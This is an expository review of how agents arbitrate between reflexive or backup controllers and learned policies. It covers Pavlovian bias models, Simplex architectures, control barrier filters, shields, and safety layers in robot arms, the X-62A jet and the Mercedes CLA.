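The pigeon's bias weakened itself, but under the same equations fear can strengthen itself. When touching a jellyfish is the better choice, pulling back brings more shocks, which increase *V*ₚ and so strengthen the bias toward withdrawal. Suppose a shock counts as −1 and a person has learned that touching is worth −0.2 and pulling back −0.8. If they always touch, *V*ₚ settles at 0.2, and withdrawal wins only when ω is above 0.75. If they always pull back, *V*ₚ settles at 0.8, and withdrawal wins when ω is above 0.43. Between these two weights, either habit can sustain itself, if we ignore random choices and any general preference for touching.

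### Weighting by control

Prediction errors indicate only indirectly whether learned actions are reliable. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain weights each system by how well it predicts reward. The Pavlovian system predicts from the cue alone, and the instrumental system predicts from the cue and the action together. The Pavlovian system's weight, *w*, is the probability that actions don't affect the outcome, given what the person has seen so far.

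If actions affect the outcome, the instrumental system predicts better and *w* falls. If they don't, both systems eventually arrive at the same average, but the instrumental system's early estimates are less accurate because it has to split its experience between the actions. The simpler Pavlovian system therefore predicts better at first, and *w* rises.

After each outcome, the model adds the logarithm of a ratio to a running total, *L*. The ratio is the probability the Pavlovian system gave to that outcome divided by the probability the instrumental system gave to it. The weight is:

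*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*L*))

Suppose a person presses a button half the time when a certain shape appears. Pressing is rewarded 75% of the time and not pressing is rewarded 25% of the time, so the shape alone predicts a reward 50% of the time. Once the person has learned these probabilities, each rewarded press changes *L* by ln(0.5/0.75), or −0.41, and each unrewarded press by ln(0.5/0.25), or +0.69. Ten presses lower *L* by about 1.3 on average. Dorfman and Gershman start *L* at 0.5, which makes *w* 0.62. Lowering *L* by 1.3 would reduce *w* to about 0.31.

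An online experiment tested the theory by having people press a button or hold back in response to shapes, for small payments. One shape was a decoy, and pressing for it paid off 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. The theory predicts that a decoy people can't control will strengthen the Pavlovian bias towards pressing, even for the other shapes.

It did in both experiments, but the effects were small. The difference between conditions was 0.31 standard deviations among 185 people who each saw one decoy, and 0.18 among 129 people who saw both. A model with a changing weight also fitted the choices better than one with a fixed weight. Dorfman and Gershman excluded about 30% of their recruits for poor accuracy. Since a strong bias causes errors, this may have removed some of the people the bias affected most.

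None of these trials involved punishment, so they don't directly show how people weight a danger response. In the shock study, control and predictability improved together, so its results fit both theories. A shock that always comes, whatever the person does, would distinguish the theories. The person soon predicts it perfectly, so Ω falls towards 0 and Mahajan and colleagues' rule reduces the weight on fear. Under Dorfman and Gershman's theory, the person has no reason to trust learned actions because none of them prevents the shock, so the Pavlovian weight stays high.

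Mahajan and colleagues cite work suggesting that the balance may depend on control rather than predictability. They argue for their own measure partly because it is easy to compute in larger tasks and stays steadier when the degree of control is constant.

### Traces of the weight in the brain

Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, looked for brain activity that follows the changing weight. They reanalysed two older experiments with about 30 people each, one using EEG and the other functional MRI. Both included trials in which people had to avoid a punishment, and the built-in response to the threat of punishment is to hold back. The model with a changing weight again fitted the choices best.

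In the EEG data, theta rhythms over the middle of the frontal cortex were weaker when the model's Pavlovian weight was higher. Earlier studies had linked this rhythm to suppressing Pavlovian responses. Gershman and colleagues interpret the rhythm as a sign that the brain needs to exert control, which is worth doing only if actions affect the outcome.

The MRI results were less clear. The inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps stop unwanted movements, was more active when people held back than when they pressed, but only when the Pavlovian weight was high. This makes sense if suppressing a press takes more effort when the bias is strong. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the Pavlovian weight, which Gershman and colleagues call surprising because most earlier studies had found more activity there when people had more control.

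The evidence for punishment is also weaker than for reward. A higher weight went with a stronger bias towards pressing when people could win money, but was barely related to their bias when they were trying to avoid a loss. This is consistent with the model if people start out expecting good outcomes, so that their built-in response to an unfamiliar cue is to press. In the MRI experiment, people did press too readily on the avoidance trials at first and held back too readily by the end.

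All these findings are correlations with a number the researchers calculated from behaviour. Mahajan and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which weak electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, another frontal area, changed people's Pavlovian bias when punishment was at stake.

### A weighted bias for search robots

*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted bias in four simulated robots that search a building for a radio beacon. The robots move around a grid of 24 by 36 one-metre cells and succeed when their combined measurements could locate the beacon to within half a metre.

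The robots respond to two kinds of cue, gates and areas without GPS. Gates are the designers' term for doors and windows, which can lead to places with a clear line of sight to the beacon. Areas without GPS put a robot's measurements at risk, rather than its hardware, because its estimate of its own position becomes much less accurate there, with a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction.

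Each action's score is:

score = *Q(s,a)* + β*g*

The term *g* is positive for a move into a gate from a cell without line of sight, negative for a move into an area without GPS, and zero otherwise. Its size is the absolute value of the current cell's learned value. The weight β is always 1. The learned values also keep their full strength, unlike in the model of Mahajan and colleagues.

The system does contain a flexible weight, but it balances two kinds of learning and leaves the Pavlovian bias alone. One learner stores action values from experience, and a planner improves its own values by replaying remembered moves. The system counts how often each one's prediction errors are close to zero. If *n* is the total number of predictions and *k* the number that were nearly right, a learner's reliability is:

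*k*(*n* + 1) / (*n* − *k*)

If the planner has been nearly right 8 times out of 10 and the other learner 5 times out of 10, their reliabilities are 44 and 11. The planner then gets 44/55, or 80%, of the weight in *Q(s,a)*.

Shan and colleagues trained the robots for 1,200 episodes of up to 800 steps and averaged the learning curves over 40 runs. The full system settled fastest, after about 200 episodes. At the end of training, robots with the bias kept well away from the area without GPS, while robots with both learners but no bias skirted its edge. Even without the planner, robots with the bias eventually completed the search in 31 steps.

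The bias also reduced the robots' reliance on planning. Without it, they kept wandering into places where rewards were hard to predict, so the system gave the planner most of the weight. The bias made their experience more regular and the stored action values more reliable.

This system is only partly hardwired. The designers fixed which cues attract and which repel, and set both the reward for entering a gate and the penalty for entering an area without GPS at 8. The robots learn the cell values that determine how strongly the cues attract or repel. The same reward and penalty also enter *Q(s,a)*, so a move into an area without GPS counts against an action twice.

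Shan and colleagues also assume that the robots already know what the cues mean. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) outlines how robots could learn this. During an initial exploration stage, a robot records how well it does after meeting each possible cue, then gives the cue a positive or negative value in proportion to its average effect. This would make the response properly Pavlovian, but the robot would have to enter some bad areas first.

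Part of the advantage over ordinary learners may come from the extra information. The designers told the robots which features of the map mattered, and this advice was good in this building. A building where the best route crossed an area without GPS would be a harder test, because β stays at 1 however often the bias is wrong.

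## Arbitration by switching: handing control to a backup response

An agent that weights its controllers against each other has to run all of them before it can act. If it switches between them instead, one controller has full control at a time, and the agent can choose it without running the others. This saves computation, but a poor switching rule can give the wrong controller full control.

### A simulated prey with three controllers

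In *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*, Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues simulated a prey animal that switches between three controllers. A predator heads roughly straight for the prey, but the prey can move twice for each of the predator's moves. At each step, the prey receives a penalty that ranges from 1 point when the predator is just under half the map's width away to 5 points when it is within a tenth of the map's width. An episode ends when the prey gets more than half the map's width away or hides behind an obstacle.

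The three controllers are:

- A reflex network, which looks at the part of the map around the prey and picks a direction. Piccolo and colleagues evolved it over 15,000 generations of 500 networks each, then froze it.
- A habit learner, which uses prediction errors to adjust its preference for each action in each situation.
- A planner, which remembers the last four outcomes of each action in each situation. It uses them to simulate ten short futures for every available action, and picks the action with the best average.

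The prey chooses between them using two running averages of its prediction error δ, one for unpleasant surprises (*N*) and one for pleasant ones (*P*):

*N* ← 0.9*N* + 0.1 × min(δ, 0)

*P* ← 0.9*P* + 0.1 × max(δ, 0)

The printed rule is:

1. If *N* < −7 and the last reward was below −3, use the reflex.
2. Otherwise, if *N* > −3 or *P* > 1, use the planner.
3. Otherwise, use the habit learner.

A reward below −3 means the predator is within a quarter of the map's width. The condition on *N* usually takes longer to meet. If δ were −10 at every step, *N* would need 12 steps to fall from 0 to below −7. The reflex therefore responds to a run of bad surprises near the predator rather than just to the predator's appearance. Since δ depends on what the prey has learned to expect, learning also changes how often the reflex acts, even though the network itself is frozen.

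The condition *N* > −3 appears to contradict the paper's explanation of it. Piccolo and colleagues want the planner to take over when the world is full of unexpected changes, but *N* is above −3 when there have been few unpleasant surprises. Under the printed rule, a prey that predicted everything perfectly would always use the planner. But in their sample run, the habit learner gradually took over during training. Reversing the inequality to *N* < −3 would fit both the explanation and this result, so the printed inequality is probably a misprint.

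Adding the reflex to the habit learner helped the prey early in training but slightly lowered its performance in the long run. Adding the planner to these two controllers also raised the average reward at first, by 0.19 over the first 300 episodes and 0.13 over the first 1,000, but lowered it later. Piccolo and colleagues suggest that better settings might reduce the long-run loss.

To test what happens when the danger disappears, Piccolo and colleagues reversed the rewards after training, so that being near the predator became pleasant. A prey with a higher threshold for *P*, which made it slower to call on the planner, kept fleeing for longer than one with the normal threshold. They intended this as a simple model of obsessive compulsive disorder, but it also shows that a switching threshold can determine how long an agent keeps avoiding something harmless.

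### The Simplex design

The prey's rule responds to surprises that have already happened, so the reflex takes over only after the prey is in trouble. An engineer who wants to prevent even a single crash needs a rule based on predictions of what will happen next.

The best-known rule of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, cites a 2001 paper by Lui Sha that describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller can be too complex to verify, as a learned policy usually is. The high-assurance controller is the backup, and it is simple enough to trust.

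In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose a programmer has a fast program that no one can verify and a slow one that is provably correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not change its contents, then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

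A command to a robot is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system carries out the command, even though it may be a poor one. Otherwise the system rejects it.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

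Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the rule formally. Let *x* be the current state, *F* a model that predicts the next state, and *S* the safe set. The action the system takes is:

- *u* = *u*_learned, if *F*(*x*, *u*_learned) is in *S*
- *u* = *u*_backup, otherwise

The rule doesn't depend on how the learned policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep neural networks that control an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

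### Safe sets and a braking robot

An agent can be unharmed even when no action can prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The safe set excludes states like this. In a Simplex system, it contains only states from which the backup controller can keep the agent inside the set indefinitely.

The guarantee follows from this definition. If a robot starts in the safe set, then at each step either the learned action leads to another state in the set, or the backup controller acts and keeps the robot there. The robot therefore never leaves the set, whatever the learned policy does.

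Take a robot moving at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller applies the brakes, which take effect after 0.1 seconds and slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking rate, the robot needs this much distance to stop:

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m

The filter must therefore intervene by the time the robot is 1.2 m from the obstacle. A filter that waits until then is permissive, meaning that it intervenes only when any further delay would be too late.

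If the designer allows for wet floors by assuming a braking deceleration of only 1 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 2 m and the filter must intervene 2.2 m from the obstacle. On a dry floor, the robot will then stop 1 m short of the obstacle. It will also slow down in places where it could safely have kept going.

Real filters check at intervals. If this one checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.2 m between checks at full speed. At 1.3 m from the obstacle, the robot is still in the safe set, but if it keeps going it will be only 1.1 m away at the next check, which is too late. The Simplex rule therefore tests the predicted next state as well as the current one.

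One formula gives the whole boundary of this robot's safe set, but for a complicated machine the boundary can be too hard to calculate. The filter can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state until the machine reaches a condition engineers know is safe, such as standing still for a ground robot or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, note that such simulations can be easier to implement than an explicit safe set but take more computing while the agent is running.

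Engineers can also combine the two methods. In *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, adding calculations during operation to those made in advance more than doubled the region researchers could verify for an inverted pendulum, so the complex controller could stay in control more often.

Simulation also allows a less trustworthy backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup only has to propose a route to safety, which the filter then checks. If the backup finds no new route at some step, the agent can follow the last one that passed the check.

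Staying in the safe set may not be enough if recovery takes too long. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting the system's course.

### The smallest sufficient correction

A Simplex filter either accepts the learned action or discards it completely. If the policy asks a car to turn slightly too sharply, the backup might stop the car even though a slightly wider turn would have been enough.

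A barrier-based filter changes the action only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If we ignore the delay in the brakes, a suitable function for the robot is the distance it has to spare, where *d* is its distance from the obstacle:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At each moment, the filter chooses the action *u* that

minimises (*u* − *u*_learned)², subject to *ḣ* + *kh* ≥ 0

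Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *k* is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets the robot use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty, more slowly when it has little, and not at all when it has none.

For this robot, *u* is acceleration and *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. At 2 m/s with a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², *ḣ* is −2 − *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ *kh* − 2. The table shows the highest acceleration the filter allows at that speed. Negative numbers mean braking, and the robot can't accelerate faster than 2 m/s² in any case.

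| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Limit if *k* = 1 | Limit if *k* = 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | no effect |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 | no effect |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 m | 0.25 m | −1.75 | −1 |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the policy commands a steady speed at 2 m. With *k* = 1, the filter makes the robot brake at 1 m/s², while with *k* = 4 it does not intervene. A larger *k* makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With no delay, a Simplex filter would do nothing until the robot was about 1 m away, then brake as hard as possible.

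The barrier-based filter therefore makes the smallest change that meets its own condition, but it may intervene sooner and more often than a Simplex filter. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of filter on a similar braking problem, the barrier-based ones were slightly more cautious.

The designer can't use distance alone as *h*, because braking changes the robot's speed immediately but its distance only later, so *ḣ* would not depend on the action. If the designer can write *h* down explicitly, the filter needs no backup controller to correct actions. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one in case no available action meets the condition.

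The same kind of function can also determine when a Simplex system should switch. Barrier certificates are functions that prove a system can't cross a given boundary, and Yang, Islam and colleagues use them in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* to work out where the backup controller can guarantee recovery.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety filter to a learned policy that controls a car following another car. The filter changes the policy's chosen acceleration only as much as needed to keep the next state safe however the lead car accelerates or brakes, up to 1.5 m/s² either way.

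To find the safe set, they start with the forbidden states, such as being too close to the lead car. They add every state from which the lead car could force a violation at the next step, whatever the following car does. They then add the states from which the lead car could force the following car into one of those, and so on. The states that remain are safe. The process has no end in principle, so they stop after a large number of rounds.

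### Shields that remove or replace actions

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events and are awkward to express as a distance from a boundary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) enforce such rules with a shield computed in advance from a formal statement of the rules and a simplified model of the world.

Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay at each setting for at least three seconds.

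The shield must allow for the worst case. If the learner opens the valve, up to 6 litres could enter the tank before the valve can close again, with nothing flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the learner closes the valve, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

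Alshiekh and colleagues find these limits by treating safety as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses how the water level changes. The winning region, *W*, contains every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. It has the same role as the safe set in a Simplex system.

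A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses:

allowed actions in state *s* = {*a* : the state after *a* is in *W*}

A post-posed shield checks the action *a* after the learner has chosen it:

- take *a*, if the state after *a* is in *W*
- otherwise take another action *a′* that leads to a state in *W*

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that engineers can derive both preemptive and post-posed shields from the same calculation. A preemptive shield needs a policy that can choose from a changing list of actions, while a post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. The two types can also affect training differently.

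A post-posed shield might replace an unsafe action with one that is safe but useless. To avoid this, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the learner rank several actions. The shield uses the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if none of the ranked actions is safe.

### Handing control back

Once the danger has passed, the backup has to return control to the learned policy. The simplest rule is to do so as soon as the policy's proposed action is safe again. This can make control switch rapidly between the two, a problem engineers call chatter.

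Suppose the braking robot must also obey a speed limit of 2 m/s, but its policy always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds, the filter checks whether the policy's next action would break the limit, and if so it brakes at 2 m/s² instead. We again ignore the delay in the brakes. At 2.0 m/s, the policy's next action would bring the robot to 2.1 m/s, so the filter brakes and the speed falls to 1.8 m/s. The policy's next action is then safe, so the filter hands back control. The speed rises to 1.9 and then to 2.0 m/s, and the filter brakes again. The cycle takes 0.3 seconds, so the robot brakes 200 times a minute.

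Using separate thresholds for entry and exit, called hysteresis, reduces how often control switches. If the filter starts braking at 2.0 m/s but doesn't hand back control until the speed falls to 1.4 m/s, each cycle takes 0.9 seconds, so the robot brakes about 67 times a minute, but its average speed falls from 1.9 to 1.7 m/s.

Hobbs and colleagues note that chatter can also wear out parts and make passengers uncomfortable. They suggest blending the learned and backup actions near the boundary as another remedy. In this example, a barrier-based filter avoids chatter by limiting the robot's acceleration to *k*(2 − *v*), so the robot approaches the speed limit smoothly.

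A minimum time between switches also prevents rapid alternation. The water tank's valve, for example, has to stay at each setting for at least three seconds. The designer has to include this delay when calculating the safe set, as Alshiekh and colleagues did. Otherwise, the shield might open the valve at 98 litres and be unable to close it before the tank overflows.

In Piccolo and colleagues' prey, the running average *N* changes slowly, so one good or bad surprise rarely switches the reflex on or off. But the other condition for the reflex depends only on the last reward. If *N* stays below −7 while the predator moves back and forth across the quarter-width line, control will still alternate between the reflex and another controller.

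Some systems hand back control only on a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a human operator's decision. Others never hand it back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task and may do it less well. A reversionary controller makes more sense if the policy is faulty, since a recovery controller would return control to it.

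### What a guarantee assumes

The proof that a filtered robot stays safe applies to a model of the robot. The braking robot's filter, for example, depends on correct values for distance, brakes and delay. The table shows what happens if the filter intervenes at a measured distance of 1.2 m and one of its assumptions is wrong.

| What is wrong | Speed of impact |
|---|---:|
| The brakes manage 1 m/s² instead of 2 | 1.4 m/s |
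| The sensor reads 0.3 m too far | 1.1 m/s |
| The brakes take 0.3 s to respond instead of 0.1 s | 1.3 m/s |
| The obstacle is moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s |

The designer can allow for such errors by making the filter intervene sooner. To cover the first three at once, it would have to act at 0.6 + 2 + 0.3 = 2.9 m, more than twice the original distance. A guarantee that covers more possible errors therefore restricts the learned policy more.

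Every such guarantee still has limits. Li and colleagues took their bound of 1.5 m/s² for the lead car from a standard test of typical city driving. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the much harder braking possible in an emergency, when the filter would be most useful.

A shield can stop protecting the agent altogether once its model turns out to be wrong. In the water tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that their model rules out as a permanent win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If water flowed in faster than the model allows, the shield would permit every action from then on, even if the tank were about to overflow.

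Damage can also change how a machine responds to its controls. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this with a backup controller that tolerates some physical faults and a monitor that can trigger a switch when the machine's behaviour becomes too uncertain.

Poor sensing caused problems in Crenshaw's laboratory, where small computer-controlled cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw used a Simplex design in the vision system that located them. In trials, the new system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level for each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

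The filter's own software has to work too. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the backup, the backup runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. A backup controller on the same computer as the learned policy could fail the first two if the policy's program overwrites the backup's memory or uses up all the processing time.

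Finally, the guarantee covers only the rules the designer wrote down. A robot that brakes for an obstacle ahead may be hit from behind. Adding a separate filter for each danger can create conflicts between the filters. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one filter for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once, the aircraft may respond to the more urgent one first and cross the airspace boundary as it climbs. A single filter that considers both could look for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground without leaving permitted airspace, but it would cost more to build.

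## Reflex layers in current robots, vehicles and aircraft

Learned policies now control robot arms, production cars and fighter jets, often with a fixed layer between the policy and the motors. Researchers have published laboratory or flight results for some of these layers, but the main descriptions of others come from their manufacturers and contain few measurements.

### A collision filter for robot arms

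A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier-based filter called AEGIS to one of these models, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter works in four steps:

1. A separate model that interprets images and text names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
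2. An object detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position and shape.
3. The software fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper.
4. At each control step, the filter checks whether the policy's next movement would close the gap too quickly. If so, it makes the smallest change that prevents this.

In the simulations, the filter limited the closing speed, in metres per second, to ten times the gap in metres. A gripper approaching at 0.2 m/s would move freely until it was 2 cm from the obstacle, and the filter would have halved its speed by the time it was 1 cm away.

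The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of the computing time for each step, and the robot receives 20 commands a second. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to name the obstacle, which requires a much larger model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) distinguishes fast geometric filters like AEGIS from safety checks that reason about language and run about once a second.

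The filter always takes precedence over the policy. Hu and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the robot's path. Over 1,600 episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it was looking for.

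On the longest tasks, however, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that it can push the arm into positions the policy rarely saw in training, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically. Longer tasks give this more chances to happen. But the filter doesn't always lower success on these tasks. In a version where the policy could move the gripper without rotating it, the filter raised success from 35.8% to 43.8%.

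Collisions still occurred in almost a third of episodes, even though Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper can't hit the obstacle. The proof holds only if the system has identified the right object and enclosed all of it. The first model sometimes names the wrong object, or the detector misplaces it. To remove stray readings, the software also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which can cut off part of the object. Nothing protects the rest of the arm, so the elbow can hit an obstacle while the gripper avoids it.

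AEGIS depends on trained networks for its trigger. It counts as hardwired only because the policy's learning doesn't change those networks or the correction rule.

On a real arm, AEGIS avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but the evidence is a video of two tasks, without success rates. The main results also don't include how often the filter intervened or how many of its corrections were unnecessary.

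Engineers can apply the same kind of filter to other rules. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues on semantic constraints, which depend on what the objects are. For example, a robot might have to keep a cup of water away from a laptop even if the two would never touch.

A filter can also calculate corrections without overriding the policy. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) records these corrections, trains the policy on them, and then deploys it without the filter.

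### When the learned model triggers the safety response

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models also detect danger, but the learned model itself does much of the detection. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models can detect a person entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop. It adds that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

According to The Robot Report, Gemini Robotics 1.5 can also trigger simpler safety systems on board the robot, for example to avoid a collision. If a robot's safety system acts only when the learned model triggers it, it won't respond to a danger the model overlooks. The AEGIS filter checks every movement, whether or not the policy has noticed a danger. Gemini's on-board systems may also have their own triggers, but neither description specifies them or gives reaction times, intervention rates or false-alarm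 rates.

### Limits on a fighter jet

Some fighter jets have a ground collision avoidance system that overrides the human pilot when it predicts a crash, rolling the aircraft level and pulling up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that takes over gradually instead, and reports tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly.

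The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin, *h*, to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*_pilot + λ*u*_backup, where λ = *e*^(−β*h*)

The designers choose β, which determines how early the backup starts to take effect. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

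Suppose the pilot tries to roll right towards forbidden airspace at 20 degrees a second, and the backup commands a left roll at 10. The aircraft receives a command to roll right at 12.5 degrees a second when λ is 0.25, and to roll left at 2.5 when λ reaches 0.75.

The formula resembles the Pavlovian weight in models of animal behaviour, but it mixes commands rather than the values of actions. Its weight depends on how much room the aircraft has left, while the flexible Pavlovian weight depends on surprise. A pilot or policy can't outweigh the backup at the boundary, however large a reward it expects.

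In September 2024, a pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and out of forbidden airspace in others. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, Guardrails returned control to the pilot.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced those limits only by capping the command, and the aircraft overshot the capped command because its controls behave in a more complicated way than the designers modeled.

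The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because λ rose and fell as the margin changed. A stronger response near the limit would reduce this but give the pilot less control. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. The results don't include how many interventions were unnecessary or how often the system updates its command.

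A human flew all these tests, so they don't show how a learned policy would respond to having its commands changed. Learned agents have flown the same aircraft in other tests. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents using an infrared sensor completed 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes the aircraft as following AI commands within limits set by the user.

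Pilots stay on board during such tests and are responsible for safety, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, has since announced flights in which an AI agent controls a converted standard F-16 under human supervision. None of these accounts gives the number of times a limit or a pilot overrode the agent.

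*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, that worked under a fixed safety filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that used reinforcement learning to train a network for live flight within six months, while earlier projects could take years.

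### A rule-based layer in a production car

The driver assistant in the Mercedes-Benz CLA can follow a route through city traffic. According to NVIDIA, which developed it with Mercedes, a neural network does the core driving while a separate safety stack, built with conventional software, runs in parallel. The safety stack is part of a larger system called Halos. NVIDIA later listed automatic emergency braking and collision warning among Halos's rule-based functions.

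A Halos product brief from NVIDIA (2025) diagrams the arbitration. The network's plan passes through safety guardrails, and either a validated plan or a fallback plan goes to the car's controls. This closely resembles a Simplex design, with the safety stack taking precedence. The brief covers Halos in general, so the version in the CLA may differ. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* mentions a "policy and safety evaluator" in NVIDIA's full driving system.

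The driver is a further backup. The CLA's assistant is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise at all times. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system should hand control back to the driver when it detects its own failure. At Levels 3 and 4, the car has to keep operating safely until it reaches a state of minimal risk.

There is little public evidence of how well the rule-based layer corrects the network. NVIDIA's descriptions don't give the layer's reaction time or how often the fallback plan replaces the network's plan. The CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, covers the whole car, so it doesn't separate the rules' contribution from the network's. NVIDIA attributes the rating partly to the car's active safety features.

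Test drives have the same limitation. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* reports that the car handled delivery bikes, manoeuvring lorries and roadworks without the driver having to step in. On an earlier drive in California, it had tended to wait and leave gaps in traffic unused. In Berlin, however, it made one right turn so assertively that a cyclist had to swerve. A passenger can't tell whether the network or the safety stack caused the caution or the mistake.

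### A fast bottom layer that is learned

The lowest and fastest layer of a robot can also be a trained network. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three layers. System 2 interprets instructions and sets goals, System 1 turns the goals into target joint positions 200 times a second, and System 0 sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

Figure's System 0 is a neural network with 10 million parameters that handles balance, contact and coordination. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

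Figure's System 0 handles balance, but it differs from a reflex because it controls the joints all the time, whether or not the robot is in danger. It has no separate trigger and doesn't override the layer above. Its response to a stumble is also learned, so further training could change it. If Figure froze System 0 and trained only the upper layers, System 0 would be fixed, but it would still be a general movement controller rather than a danger response.

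AEGIS has the opposite combination. It sends corrections only a fiftieth as often as System 0 sends commands, but retraining the robot's policy doesn't change AEGIS's correction rule. An engineer therefore can't tell from a layer's speed or position whether it is hardwired.

The company Figure shows the robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute task with 61 actions and no human help. This demonstrates that learned low-level control can work, but Figure doesn't report how often the robot falls or fails. Google DeepMind also uses learning for balance. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that controls a humanoid's whole body and adjusts its centre of gravity as it moves.

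### The missing intervention and false-alarm rates

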